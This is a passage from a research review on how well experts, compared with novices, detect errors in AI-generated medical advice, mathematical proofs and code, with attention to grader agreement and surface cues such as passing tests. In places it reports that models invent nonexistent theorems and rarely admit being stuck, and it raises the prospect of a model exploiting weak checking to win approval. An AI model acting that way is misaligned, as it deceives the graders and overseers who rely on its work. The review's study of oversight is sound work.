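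epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, which suggests that they didn't notice the errors. Some may still have noticed a problem and not bothered to correct it, or corrected it badly. All the participants were physicians, so the experiment can't show whether a nurse or a member of the public would have missed more. The miss rate alone is also not enough to calculate d′.

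General cardiologists did better with a model's help in a randomised trial by O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Nine cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google whose written assessment they could read and question. Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then graded the cardiologists' assessments without knowing which were aided. They found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones. Content was missing from 37.4% of the unaided assessments and 17.8% of the aided ones.

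The trial shows that generalists can check a model's work well enough to benefit from it. In one case, AMIE reported a nonexistent abnormality of the heart muscle, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, it reported that one of two measurements of heart function had to be wrong. The cardiologist found from the patient's records that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between them.

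It is harder to say how many of AMIE's errors the generalists missed. They reported likely clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of cases and said that AMIE had left nothing out in 93.5%, but those figures count only what they noticed. The subspecialists found important content missing from almost 18% of the aided assessments, so the generalists probably missed some of AMIE's omissions, although they may have introduced some of the omissions themselves. The trial had no planted errors, and nobody with less training than a cardiologist used AMIE. The subspecialists can't serve as a more expert comparison group because they graded the final assessments and did not check AMIE's drafts under the same conditions.

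In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 physicians with different levels of expertise from one Chinese hospital. Seven were in each of four groups: doctors just past residency, senior doctors in other specialities, haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician read five patient records and made a diagnosis, then a second after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

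At first, the two haematology groups did clearly better than the other two. After the physicians saw the model's list, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The non-specialists improved, while the specialists, who had started high, did not improve significantly. When the model's advice was right, expertise therefore mattered less after the physicians had seen it.

Expertise might have mattered more when the correct disease was missing from the list, but Yu and colleagues did not report that result separately for each group. Across all 28 physicians, a list without the correct disease greatly raised the odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse, though the size of the increase is very uncertain (estimated odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to nearly 5,900). More importantly, the analysis combined answers that stayed the same with answers that got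 worse. A list that leaves out the right disease will seldom help anyone find it, so much of this result could reflect missing help rather than harm. To measure whether expertise protects doctors from misleading lists, we would need to know how many correct first diagnoses the specialists and the non-specialists each gave up after seeing one.

The physicians rated the model's information much lower when the correct disease was missing, but they gave these ratings after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show whether the physicians could recognise a bad list without knowing the answer.

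### Trials of faulty advice from language models

Training doctors to use AI does not seem to stop wrong advice from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which erroneous model advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The review also describes a randomised trial in which doctors made too little use of good advice. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Making doctors more suspicious of AI would not correct this underuse and could make it worse.

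The form of the advice may matter as much as the doctor's training. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three received GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, each in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

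When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the single diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was right. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed it 30% of the time. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses gave its incorrect top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate overall, 12 percentage points ahead of the radiologists who worked alone.

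The list is the format closest to how doctors normally work. They call it a differential diagnosis, and they learn to make one so that they don't settle on the first idea that comes to mind. If radiologists check a list less carefully because it looks like a colleague's reasoning, this would be the same kind of substitution described for the pharmacist and the drug classes. Even on cases from their own subspecialty, radiologists were significantly more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the list.

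Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that seeing five named options may make people forget that the answer could be something else. That could happen to anyone, but the experiment included no one from outside radiology, so it could not test this. The three groups were also not shown the same errors. GPT-4's single diagnosis was wrong in five cases, the top diagnosis on its list in seven, and its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning in four. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

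## Comparisons in mathematics: how mathematicians and students judge proofs

Unlike the doctors who judged images, someone checking a mathematical proof usually has only the text. A proof is a series of statements that should each follow from earlier ones or from known facts, so one bad step makes it invalid even if its conclusion is true. Correct notation and tidy algebra can make a proof look right even when its logic is wrong.

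### Six proofs and an eye tracker

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics students at an English university. The students had done well at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based courses. Each person read six short proofs on a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid. Cameras hidden in the screen recorded where they looked.

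The first four proofs were attempts to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. The researchers told participants that students had written them. The other two, supposedly submitted to a popular mathematics journal, concerned a calculus formula and prime numbers. All six proofs argue for true statements, so participants couldn't find the bad ones by looking for a false conclusion.

| Proof | Main feature | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Students accepting (of 18) |
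|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concludes that 3 times something, plus 1, is divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Sound, but clumsily written | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Leaves out the key step | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes what it is supposed to prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Takes a limit in calculus without justifying it | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians accepted them in 0 of 36 judgements and the students in 28 of 54 (52%), about the rate expected from random guessing.

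Proof 4 starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, but then sets n = 3m, which already assumes that n is a multiple of 3. The algebra that follows, (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²), is correct, so a reader who checks only the equations will find nothing wrong.

Proof 6 is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 also leaves remainder 1. The next step is the false claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The rest of the proof follows correctly from the false claim.

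A rough estimate of d′ requires at least one correct proof, and only Proof 2 can be treated as correct. Students accepted Proof 2 61% of the time and the incorrect proofs 52% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.24 and a c of −0.16. Mathematicians accepted Proof 2 58% of the time and never accepted an incorrect proof. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, their d′ is about 2.4 and their c about +1.0. The mathematicians were therefore much better than the students at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones, and apparently stricter.

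The evidence for the mathematicians' strictness is weak, because it depends on one proof and on what counts as valid. One mathematician rejected Proof 2 because its parts were in the wrong order. The instructions may also have made the mathematicians stricter, since they thought they were reading students' work. Inglis and Alcock did not score the answers for correctness, because the validity of Proofs 2, 3 and 5 is debatable.

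The evidence that expertise protects against clear errors is much stronger. But the proofs were short, undergraduate-level, and well within what the mathematicians knew, so the result doesn't show how well they would judge proofs at the edge of their competence.

### How the two groups read

Students and mathematicians didn't differ significantly in total reading time, but students spent 55% of it looking at formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae. The mathematicians' share was lower because they spent longer on the words, which contain most of a proof's logic.

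Inglis and Alcock take this as support for an earlier suggestion that students concentrate on surface features such as notation and calculation. Formulae aren't surface cues in themselves, since they can be wrong, as one is in Proof 1. But the correct algebra in Proof 4 is no evidence that the proof is valid, and a reader who focuses mostly on it could easily miss the assumption above it.

The mathematicians also moved between lines nearly 50% more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. The mathematicians were probably looking for the unstated justification, called a warrant, that connects one line to the next.

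To test this, the researchers counted how often people reading Proof 6 looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, and students did it 5.0 more times. But six steps needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are totals, someone who looked back more often at every step would also show a larger difference. The eye movements therefore fit the explanation but don't establish it. They also can't show that looking back exposed the errors, because a student could look back at the false line about prime factors and still not think of 9.

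Experts' descriptions of how they read may be unreliable. Some of the eight mathematicians interviewed for Weber's (2008) *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* said they skimmed a proof for its structure before checking the details. In the eye-tracking experiment, the mathematicians typically didn't reach the last line until half their reading time had passed. One of them said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. A developer who bases grading instructions on what experts say they do could teach a method the experts don't use.

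Mathematicians do not always prove a step that they doubt. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports 77 occasions in the interview study when a mathematician was unsure about a step. On 15 of these, the mathematician worked out a proof. On 33 they sketched an informal argument, and on 19 they tried examples, sometimes only one.

Trying examples exposes the false line in Proof 6 if the reader gets as far as 9, but a reader who stops after 5 will believe it. Other false claims hold for far more examples before they fail. For example, 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any positive integer n up to 10²⁵, but it is for some larger n.

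### A famous name on an argument

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports three experiments on whether an author's reputation changes how convincing an argument seems. In the first, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated three arguments from 0 to 100. For each argument, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the participant where it came from.

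In one argument, which was openly heuristic, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers reasoned that the digits of π behave as if they were random, so a run of a million sevens should occur somewhere. Another, by J. E. Littlewood, relied on a picture. The third was a formal textbook proof about the size of prime numbers.

The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, in case the first proof had been too easy or a textbook was not a prestigious enough source. The third, with 214 mathematicians, returned to the textbook proof. Participants were told to use only the information in the argument, to make sure that the name was not just changing how they understood the question. The table shows the average rating without and then with the author's name.

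| Participants | Heuristic argument | Visual argument | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 46 → 51 | 41 → 34 | 74 → 75 |
| Mathematicians, first experiment | 36 → 46 | 36 → 53 | 82 → 80 |
| Mathematicians, second experiment | 28 → 40 | 40 → 64 | 79 → 79 |
| Mathematicians, third experiment | 24 → 36 | 36 → 48 | 90 → 84 |

Gowers's name raised ratings of the heuristic argument when the researchers analysed students and mathematicians together. The evidence for students alone is weak, because their ratings rose by about 5 points, hardly more than the standard error. Mathematicians' ratings rose by between 10 and 12 points in all three experiments. Names had no significant effect on ratings of the formal proofs.

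Littlewood's name influenced only the mathematicians' ratings of the visual argument. In the first experiment, it raised their ratings by 17 points, while the students' ratings fell by a statistically insignificant 6 or 7. The participants' comments suggest why. Of the 36 students who commented, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians. Twelve mathematicians, but no students, discussed how easily someone could turn the picture into a proof.

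This resembles substitution, since a cue affected experts but not novices. But it does not amount to a blind spot specific to experts, because Littlewood's argument was not wrong, and a mathematician's reputation is real, if imperfect, evidence that an argument is sound. The students were not swayed by Littlewood's name because they followed a rule that also led many of them to dismiss a good argument.

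Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain these results with a simple model. A reader first judges the argument itself, and the author's name can help settle the question only if the reader is still unsure. The formal proofs left little doubt, so the name had no effect. The picture left the mathematicians unsure, so the name could influence them, but the students had already ruled the picture out.

If the model is right, expertise protects graders from a cue only where they know enough to judge the answer without it. A mathematician checking a routine proof can ignore who wrote it, but may rely on the author's name when the proof is in a neighbouring field or they don't have time to finish checking. Knowing more can also make a reader less certain, as it did with the picture, because they see possibilities that a beginner would dismiss.

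The researchers built the model after seeing the first results, and they never measured uncertainty directly. The students' average ratings of the picture, 41 and 34, were also close to the 36 that mathematicians gave it without a name, so the ratings alone don't show that the students were more certain. The researchers did not test the prediction that a name would matter for a very difficult formal proof.

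Surveys suggest that who wrote a proof would affect how some mathematicians judge it. Weber and colleagues report that 83% of 118 mathematicians said they were often very confident in a journal proof because they trusted its author. Referees are supposed to check the proof, but 39% of 54 experienced referees said the same about refereeing, while 41% disagreed.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians proofs with small omissions and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Most accepted them. When the researchers attributed the same proofs to a student, the mathematicians were more critical. One admitted that they had assumed the colleague's proof would be correct. The omissions may also matter more in a student's work, because a student has to show that they know the missing steps.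 The mathematicians also all saw the colleague's version first, so some of the later criticism may have come from rereading the proof.

### Errors or different standards?

Some of the mathematicians who split six to six on the calculus proof may have missed a mistake, or they may have disagreed about how much a proof can leave out. For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 mathematicians a proof of the same formula, that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant.

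The usual rule for integrating a power of x fails for 1/x because it would require dividing by zero. The proof instead integrates powers of x with exponents near −1, then lets the exponent approach −1. This swaps the order of taking a limit and integrating, which is not valid in general. It is valid here, but the proof doesn't include the justification.

Weber and colleagues report that 29 of the mathematicians (27%) called the proof valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

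The researchers then told everyone that another mathematician had objected to the swap. If those who accepted the proof had just overlooked the problem, most should have changed their minds. More than 80% of both groups found the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof said it didn't make the proof invalid. About 19 of those who had rejected the proof (24%) agreed, and presumably had rejected it for other reasons. In total, about 43 of the 109 thought the problem didn't invalidate the proof.

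This is good evidence that the mathematicians had different standards, although some may have been reluctant to reverse a judgement they had just made. A developer's labels can therefore depend on which experts it hires. A team of applied mathematicians would split evenly on this proof, while a team of pure mathematicians would almost certainly reject it by majority vote.

Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted a visual one, while agreement on the other three was above 98%. The mathematicians regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree with their judgments.

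So experts seem to agree when a proof has a plain mistake or uses standard methods without large gaps. They disagree about unusual methods and about how much an author may omit. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, found that referees also sometimes disagree about whether a gap is substantial. Proof 2 doesn't fit this pattern well, because five of the 12 mathematicians rejected it even though it uses standard methods. Its poor presentation and supposed student author may explain some of those rejections.

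Disagreement between graders is therefore not always an error. The grading instructions should specify who the proof is for and which steps it can leave out. If graders still disagree after that, it is more likely that one of them missed something.

### Expert graders and AI proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, gave their judges instructions of this kind. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The problems came from school and undergraduate competitions. The judges could see an official solution when there was one, but not which model had written the proof.

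Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. About 43% of the proofs in the collection were correct, so the judges would have agreed on about half by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.80. That is good, but lower than the 0.912 for ProfBench, where most of the criteria were narrow. Judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

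The researchers estimated how often a single judge was wrong. If each judge makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, but the estimate depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. If 5% of the proofs had a flaw that every judge misses, the same agreement rate would mean that each judge is wrong about 10% of the time.

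Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error, not because the judges had different standards. An average error rate therefore understates how often judges accept wrong proofs. If all the mistakes were missed errors and 57% of the proofs were wrong, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs, even assuming the judges made mistakes independently.

Partway through the project, the judges began to receive a list of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own, and concluded that the lists had not biased the judges. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the lists could have helped on some proofs and misled on others. Judges might also be less likely to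 look for a flaw that the list omits, just as the radiologists found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

Errors in the labels also limit how well they can measure a grader's accuracy. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 90.8% of the proofs in a test, about as often as two judges agreed with each other. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect grader would match only 95% of them. As models get better at checking proofs, label errors will account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

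*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) uses research-level problems, which few people can grade. The mathematician who wrote each problem also grades the answers, from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote them. The 2026 version has 77 problems by 44 mathematicians. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of them completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. The gap between the first two is about two problems, so a few grading mistakes could reverse their order.

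When other judges regraded a small sample, agreement on the overall score was around 90%. On a four-point scale, this is more impressive if it means identical scores than if it includes scores one point apart. The judges agreed less consistently on whether an answer showed particular qualities, such as useful reasoning. As with the calculus proof, mathematicians can agree about what an answer contains and still value it differently.

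A problem's author is probably the best-informed grader available, but may find it harder to judge a solution that uses an unexpected method. For the 23 problems that their authors described as open research questions, there may be no solution to compare an answer with.

Schmitt and colleagues also found that the models almost never admitted to being stuck and often relied on results that don't exist. Invented theorems could be particularly effective at misleading mathematicians, because they routinely rely on published results without checking the proofs. In the survey of 118 mathematicians, 72% said they often believed a proof was correct because it had appeared in a journal. Trusting journals is a sensible way to deal with a large literature, but the habit may be dangerous when the author is a model that makes up references. Neither grading project included novices, so we can't tell from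 them whether experts are more vulnerable to this than other people.

### Labels from a proof checker

Mathematicians can check some answers without relying on graders' opinions. In formal languages such as Lean and Isabelle, an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a program can check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, assumptions or results already checked, so fluent writing and a famous name don't affect the outcome.

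The checker would accept Proof 6 only if it included a proof that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. That claim is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The argument would therefore fail at the line that eight students accepted.

But the checker will also reject a sound argument if somebody has translated it badly or left out a detail. To label a written proof wrong with confidence, a researcher needs a checked proof that one of its essential steps is false. For Proof 6, that checked proof takes only a short calculation with the number 9.

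Conversely, a checked proof of a theorem doesn't make every written proof of it valid. Even if someone proved all six theorems from the eye-tracking experiment in Lean, Proofs 1, 4 and 6 would still be wrong. AI answers can also reach the right result without a correct proof. Dekoninck and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 did almost 30% worse on a set of competition problems when it needed a correct proof as well as the right final answer. A machine-checked label therefore applies to a written proof only if that proof makes the same argument as the checked one, step by step.

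Within those limits, researchers could build matched pairs of right and wrong proofs without asking a panel of experts to label them. Proof 6, for example, can be corrected by doubling the product of the primes, squaring the result and adding 1, instead of adding 4 to the product. Every prime factor of a number made this way does leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the contradiction follows. The labels for both versions would then be based on machine-checked steps.

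The supply of formal proofs used to be a serious constraint. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many undergraduate competition problems in ordinary language as the best specialised model solved in Lean. Human judges graded the ordinary-language proofs, so some that were counted as correct may contain errors the judges missed. Both models are old, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do.

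People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that is much easier to prove than the original, and the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Whoever checks the statement has to know both the mathematics and the formal language, but may only have to read a few lines instead of the whole proof.

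## Comparisons in programming: experience and the detection of wrong code

A grader can run code, unlike a written proof. But running a program shows only what it does with the inputs tried, whereas a proof checker covers every case a theorem applies to. Knowing which inputs to try may therefore matter more for catching wrong code than knowing the programming language well.

### Wrong answers to programmers' questions

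In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found errors in 52% of the answers. The model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, so that figure is only of historical interest. The types of error matter more here. Only 2% of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which a computer would report at once, while 48% were errors of logic and 39% were wrong uses of library functions.

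Twelve people, eleven students and one software engineer, then judged some of the answers. They had three to eight years of programming experience. Each had 20 minutes to judge a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each of up to eight questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants could run the code and search the web, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

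The 12 participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. All of them had run code from at least one answer, so being able to test code was not enough to prevent these mistakes. Limited time probably contributed, since participants got through about five questions on average, or roughly two minutes per answer. They did worst when checking an answer meant running it or reading long documentation. They correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so few of them can have mistaken ChatGPT for a human expert.

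Seven participants said the logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors.

This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help. Participants rated their own familiarity, and they could skip topics they didn't know, which removed some of the least familiar cases. The study also had only 56 pairs of ratings. If familiarity had reduced the share of missed errors from 50% to 30%, a study of this size would have had at best about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. Kabir and colleagues did not report how often people rejected ChatGPT's correct answers, so we can't calculate d′.

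### Engineering students and physics solutions

Students missed far fewer errors in answers to physics problems in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). The 38 engineering students had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each judged GPT-5.1's answers to four multiple-choice problems, which came with short explanations. Two answers were right and two were wrong.

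The students accepted wrong answers in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). That gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about +0.3, so they discriminated well and were somewhat strict. However, 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections came from a single question about electricity and magnetism, so the strictness may have had more to do with that question than with the students. Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors, but this seems harsh because the students caught 92% of them.

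Students who used AI more often had lower scores (ρ = −0.36, p = .025). The score counted wrongful rejections as well as wrongful acceptances, and rejections made up 16 of the 22 mistakes, so heavy users may have rejected more right answers rather than accepted more wrong ones. Students who were more confident that they could detect AI errors also tended to score lower (ρ = −0.30, p = .066). We would expect this from the research on overclaiming, but it could be chance.

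The two studies used different tasks and neither compared experts with novices, so the gap between 8% and 39% doesn't show that engineering students are better graders than programmers. A student can solve a short multiple-choice problem and compare the result with the model's choice, while a programmer reading a long answer has many separate claims to check.

### Developers with different amounts of experience

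More recent experiments have involved more professional developers, but most of them measured something other than whether people catch wrong code.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers to build part of a website with user accounts. Some used the free version of Google's Gemini, some the paid version, and some no AI. The researchers checked the code for five kinds of security weakness. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, while neither version of Gemini made a significant difference. The experienced developers may have noticed flaws in Gemini's suggestions or written better code themselves, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

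Jost and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with security experience were less likely to trust and copy an AI assistant's output. They may have been better at telling good output from bad, or only stricter about all of it.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a debugging experiment, compared results by experience. Programmers with less than five years of experience did much better with a language model's help, while more experienced programmers did slightly better without it. But the programs were in Eiffel, and programmers who knew that language well seemed to benefit most from the model. General experience and knowledge of a language may therefore have different effects, although the results are too coarse to be sure. Fixing bugs with a model's help is also a different task from judging somebody else's solution.

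The experiment closest to grading is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026). In code review, a developer checks a proposed change before it becomes part of the software. The 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as written by a person or by an AI made no detectable difference. The main findings do not concern experience, which might help most with complex code.

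Experienced developers can also be distracted by an AI's comments on code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code, as the lists of possible problems may have done for the judges of mathematical proofs.

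Some studies used planted errors but can't show what expertise adds. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, report that 17 of 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, did not notice planted security flaws. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom exercise with bugs planted in AI-written code, but only students took part. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, planted faults in code that 32 practitioners reviewed, but they studied eye movements and did not score whether anyone found the faults.

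It therefore seems that no study has directly compared how experienced and inexperienced developers judge the same mixture of right and wrong AI-written code, scoring both kinds of mistake. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory that the effect of AI on software depends on the reviewers' expertise and how a team organises its reviews. This is a plausible summary of what many developers already believe, but the researchers present it as a theory for others to test.

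### When passing tests becomes a cue

On many projects, an automated system tests each proposed change and shows the reviewer whether it passed. A pass is evidence that the code works, but it acts as a surface cue when the tests are so weak that wrong code would also pass.

Suppose half of a model's functions are right, and the right ones always pass their tests. If nine out of ten wrong functions fail, a function that passes has a 91% chance of being right. If only two out of ten fail, the chance is 56%. The reviewer sees "all tests passed" in both cases.

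Weak tests are especially dangerous when the model writes both the tests and the code, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) warns that faulty or incomplete tests can hide defects and give false confidence. It also found that reviewers discussing tests on GitHub paid more attention to superficial improvements, and less to finding defects, than reviewers on another platform, Gerrit. A model trained to win approval could learn to exploit weak checking. Wen and colleagues examined this possibility in the programming part of an experiment described later.

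Some evidence suggests that passing tests affect reviewers. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that participation in reviews depended on whether the automated checks had passed, and suggested that a pass gives reviewers confidence. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a change was labelled as machine-generated. The reviewers may have been relying on the tests or looking for gaps in them, and eye movements alone can't show which.

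Developers say they are careful when they review AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves could be enough evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage (how much of the code the tests run) for AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain after review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one.

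These answers suggest that people set a stricter acceptance threshold for AI-written code, but they may not review code the way they say they do. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, humans wrote all the code, but some of it was falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the code with this label for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, but not more thoroughly. Yet 20 of the 32 said the label had not changed their criteria.

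Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Insecure by design?* that many less experienced developers treat "it works" as the main sign of quality because they don't know what a security flaw looks like. The paper's example is AI-written code that lets visitors upload files to a website. It does this correctly, so it would pass a test that uploads a holiday photo, but it also lets an attacker overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found security weaknesses in every script it examined, and argues that a non-expert reading the code would not see them.

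Glas and colleagues add that experienced developers also trust AI-written code too much. A passing test may persuade them because it has usually been a good sign in their own work. If so, passing tests could mislead both groups, and might mislead experienced reviewers more. No study described here tests this, but the four-version design from the simvastatin example could if the cue were a report of passing tests.

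Experience alone may not protect much against cognitive biases. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) cites research in which more experience in a field did not reduce them. It recommends trying to make the code fail, because tests designed to prove the code wrong work better.

### A function that passes the obvious tests

Suppose a grader asks a model for a Python function that shortens a piece of text to fit a limit. If the text already fits, the function should leave it alone. The model writes this:

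```python
def shorten(text, limit):
    """Return text in at most limit characters, ending in '...' if cut."""
    if len(text) < limit:
        return text
    return text[:limit - 3] + "..."
```

The function has a sensible name, a clear description and a conventional layout. The table shows what it does with a limit of 10 characters.

| Text | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat |
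| blackcurrant jam | blackcu... | blackcu... |
| strawberry | strawberry | strawbe... |

"Strawberry" has exactly ten letters, so it fits and should stay whole, but the function cuts it because the third line uses `<` (less than) where it needs `<=` (less than or equal to). The first two tests run every line of the function, so a report would show that all tests passed with 100% coverage.

A novice would probably try a short word and a long phrase, see the right results and accept the function. They might also spend time on `text[:limit - 3]`, which looks complicated but works in these tests. An experienced developer would be more likely to ask what the `<` does when the two sides are equal, and to try texts of 9, 10 and 11 letters. But if the developer recognises the usual pattern and sees the report of full coverage, they might not test the function at all. These are guesses about typical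 behaviour, not experimental findings.

A novice who happens to try "strawberry" will catch the error without knowing anything about Python. In this example, choosing the right test matters more than knowing Python.

The function also fails with very small limits. With a limit of 2, it turns "hello" into "hell...", which is longer than the original. A grader who finds only this fault is right to reject the function but has missed the other one. Grading forms for code should therefore require an input that makes the code fail. Anyone can then run the code on that input and confirm that the grader found a real error. A pharmacist's reasons for rejecting advice about drugs are much harder to check.

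Experts may not be needed to catch bugs like the one in the third line. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI model Claude reviewed five functions with textbook boundary errors, including one that mishandled text of exactly the maximum length. Claude caught all five every time. The paper also reports tests of four models on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

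One of these bugs was in a function that calculates the insurance premium for part of a year. It always divided by 365, when the convention was to divide by the actual number of days in the year. If a customer pays $1,830 for a leap year and cancels after 100 days, the insurer has earned $500, but the function gives $501.37. In an ordinary year the result would be correct. An excellent programmer who doesn't know the convention could test this function with every kind of unusual input and still accept it. The expert grader for this function is someone who knows how insurers count days, even if they have never written code.

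## Comparisons in law and research: professional judgement and the well-formed citation

Anyone who learns how insurers count days can confirm that the premium function is wrong. Legal questions are often harder to settle, because a statute can have two reasonable readings. Researchers can still test whether legal training protects people from an irrelevant cue by changing a detail that should make no legal difference and seeing whose verdict changes.

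### Judges and the politics of a case

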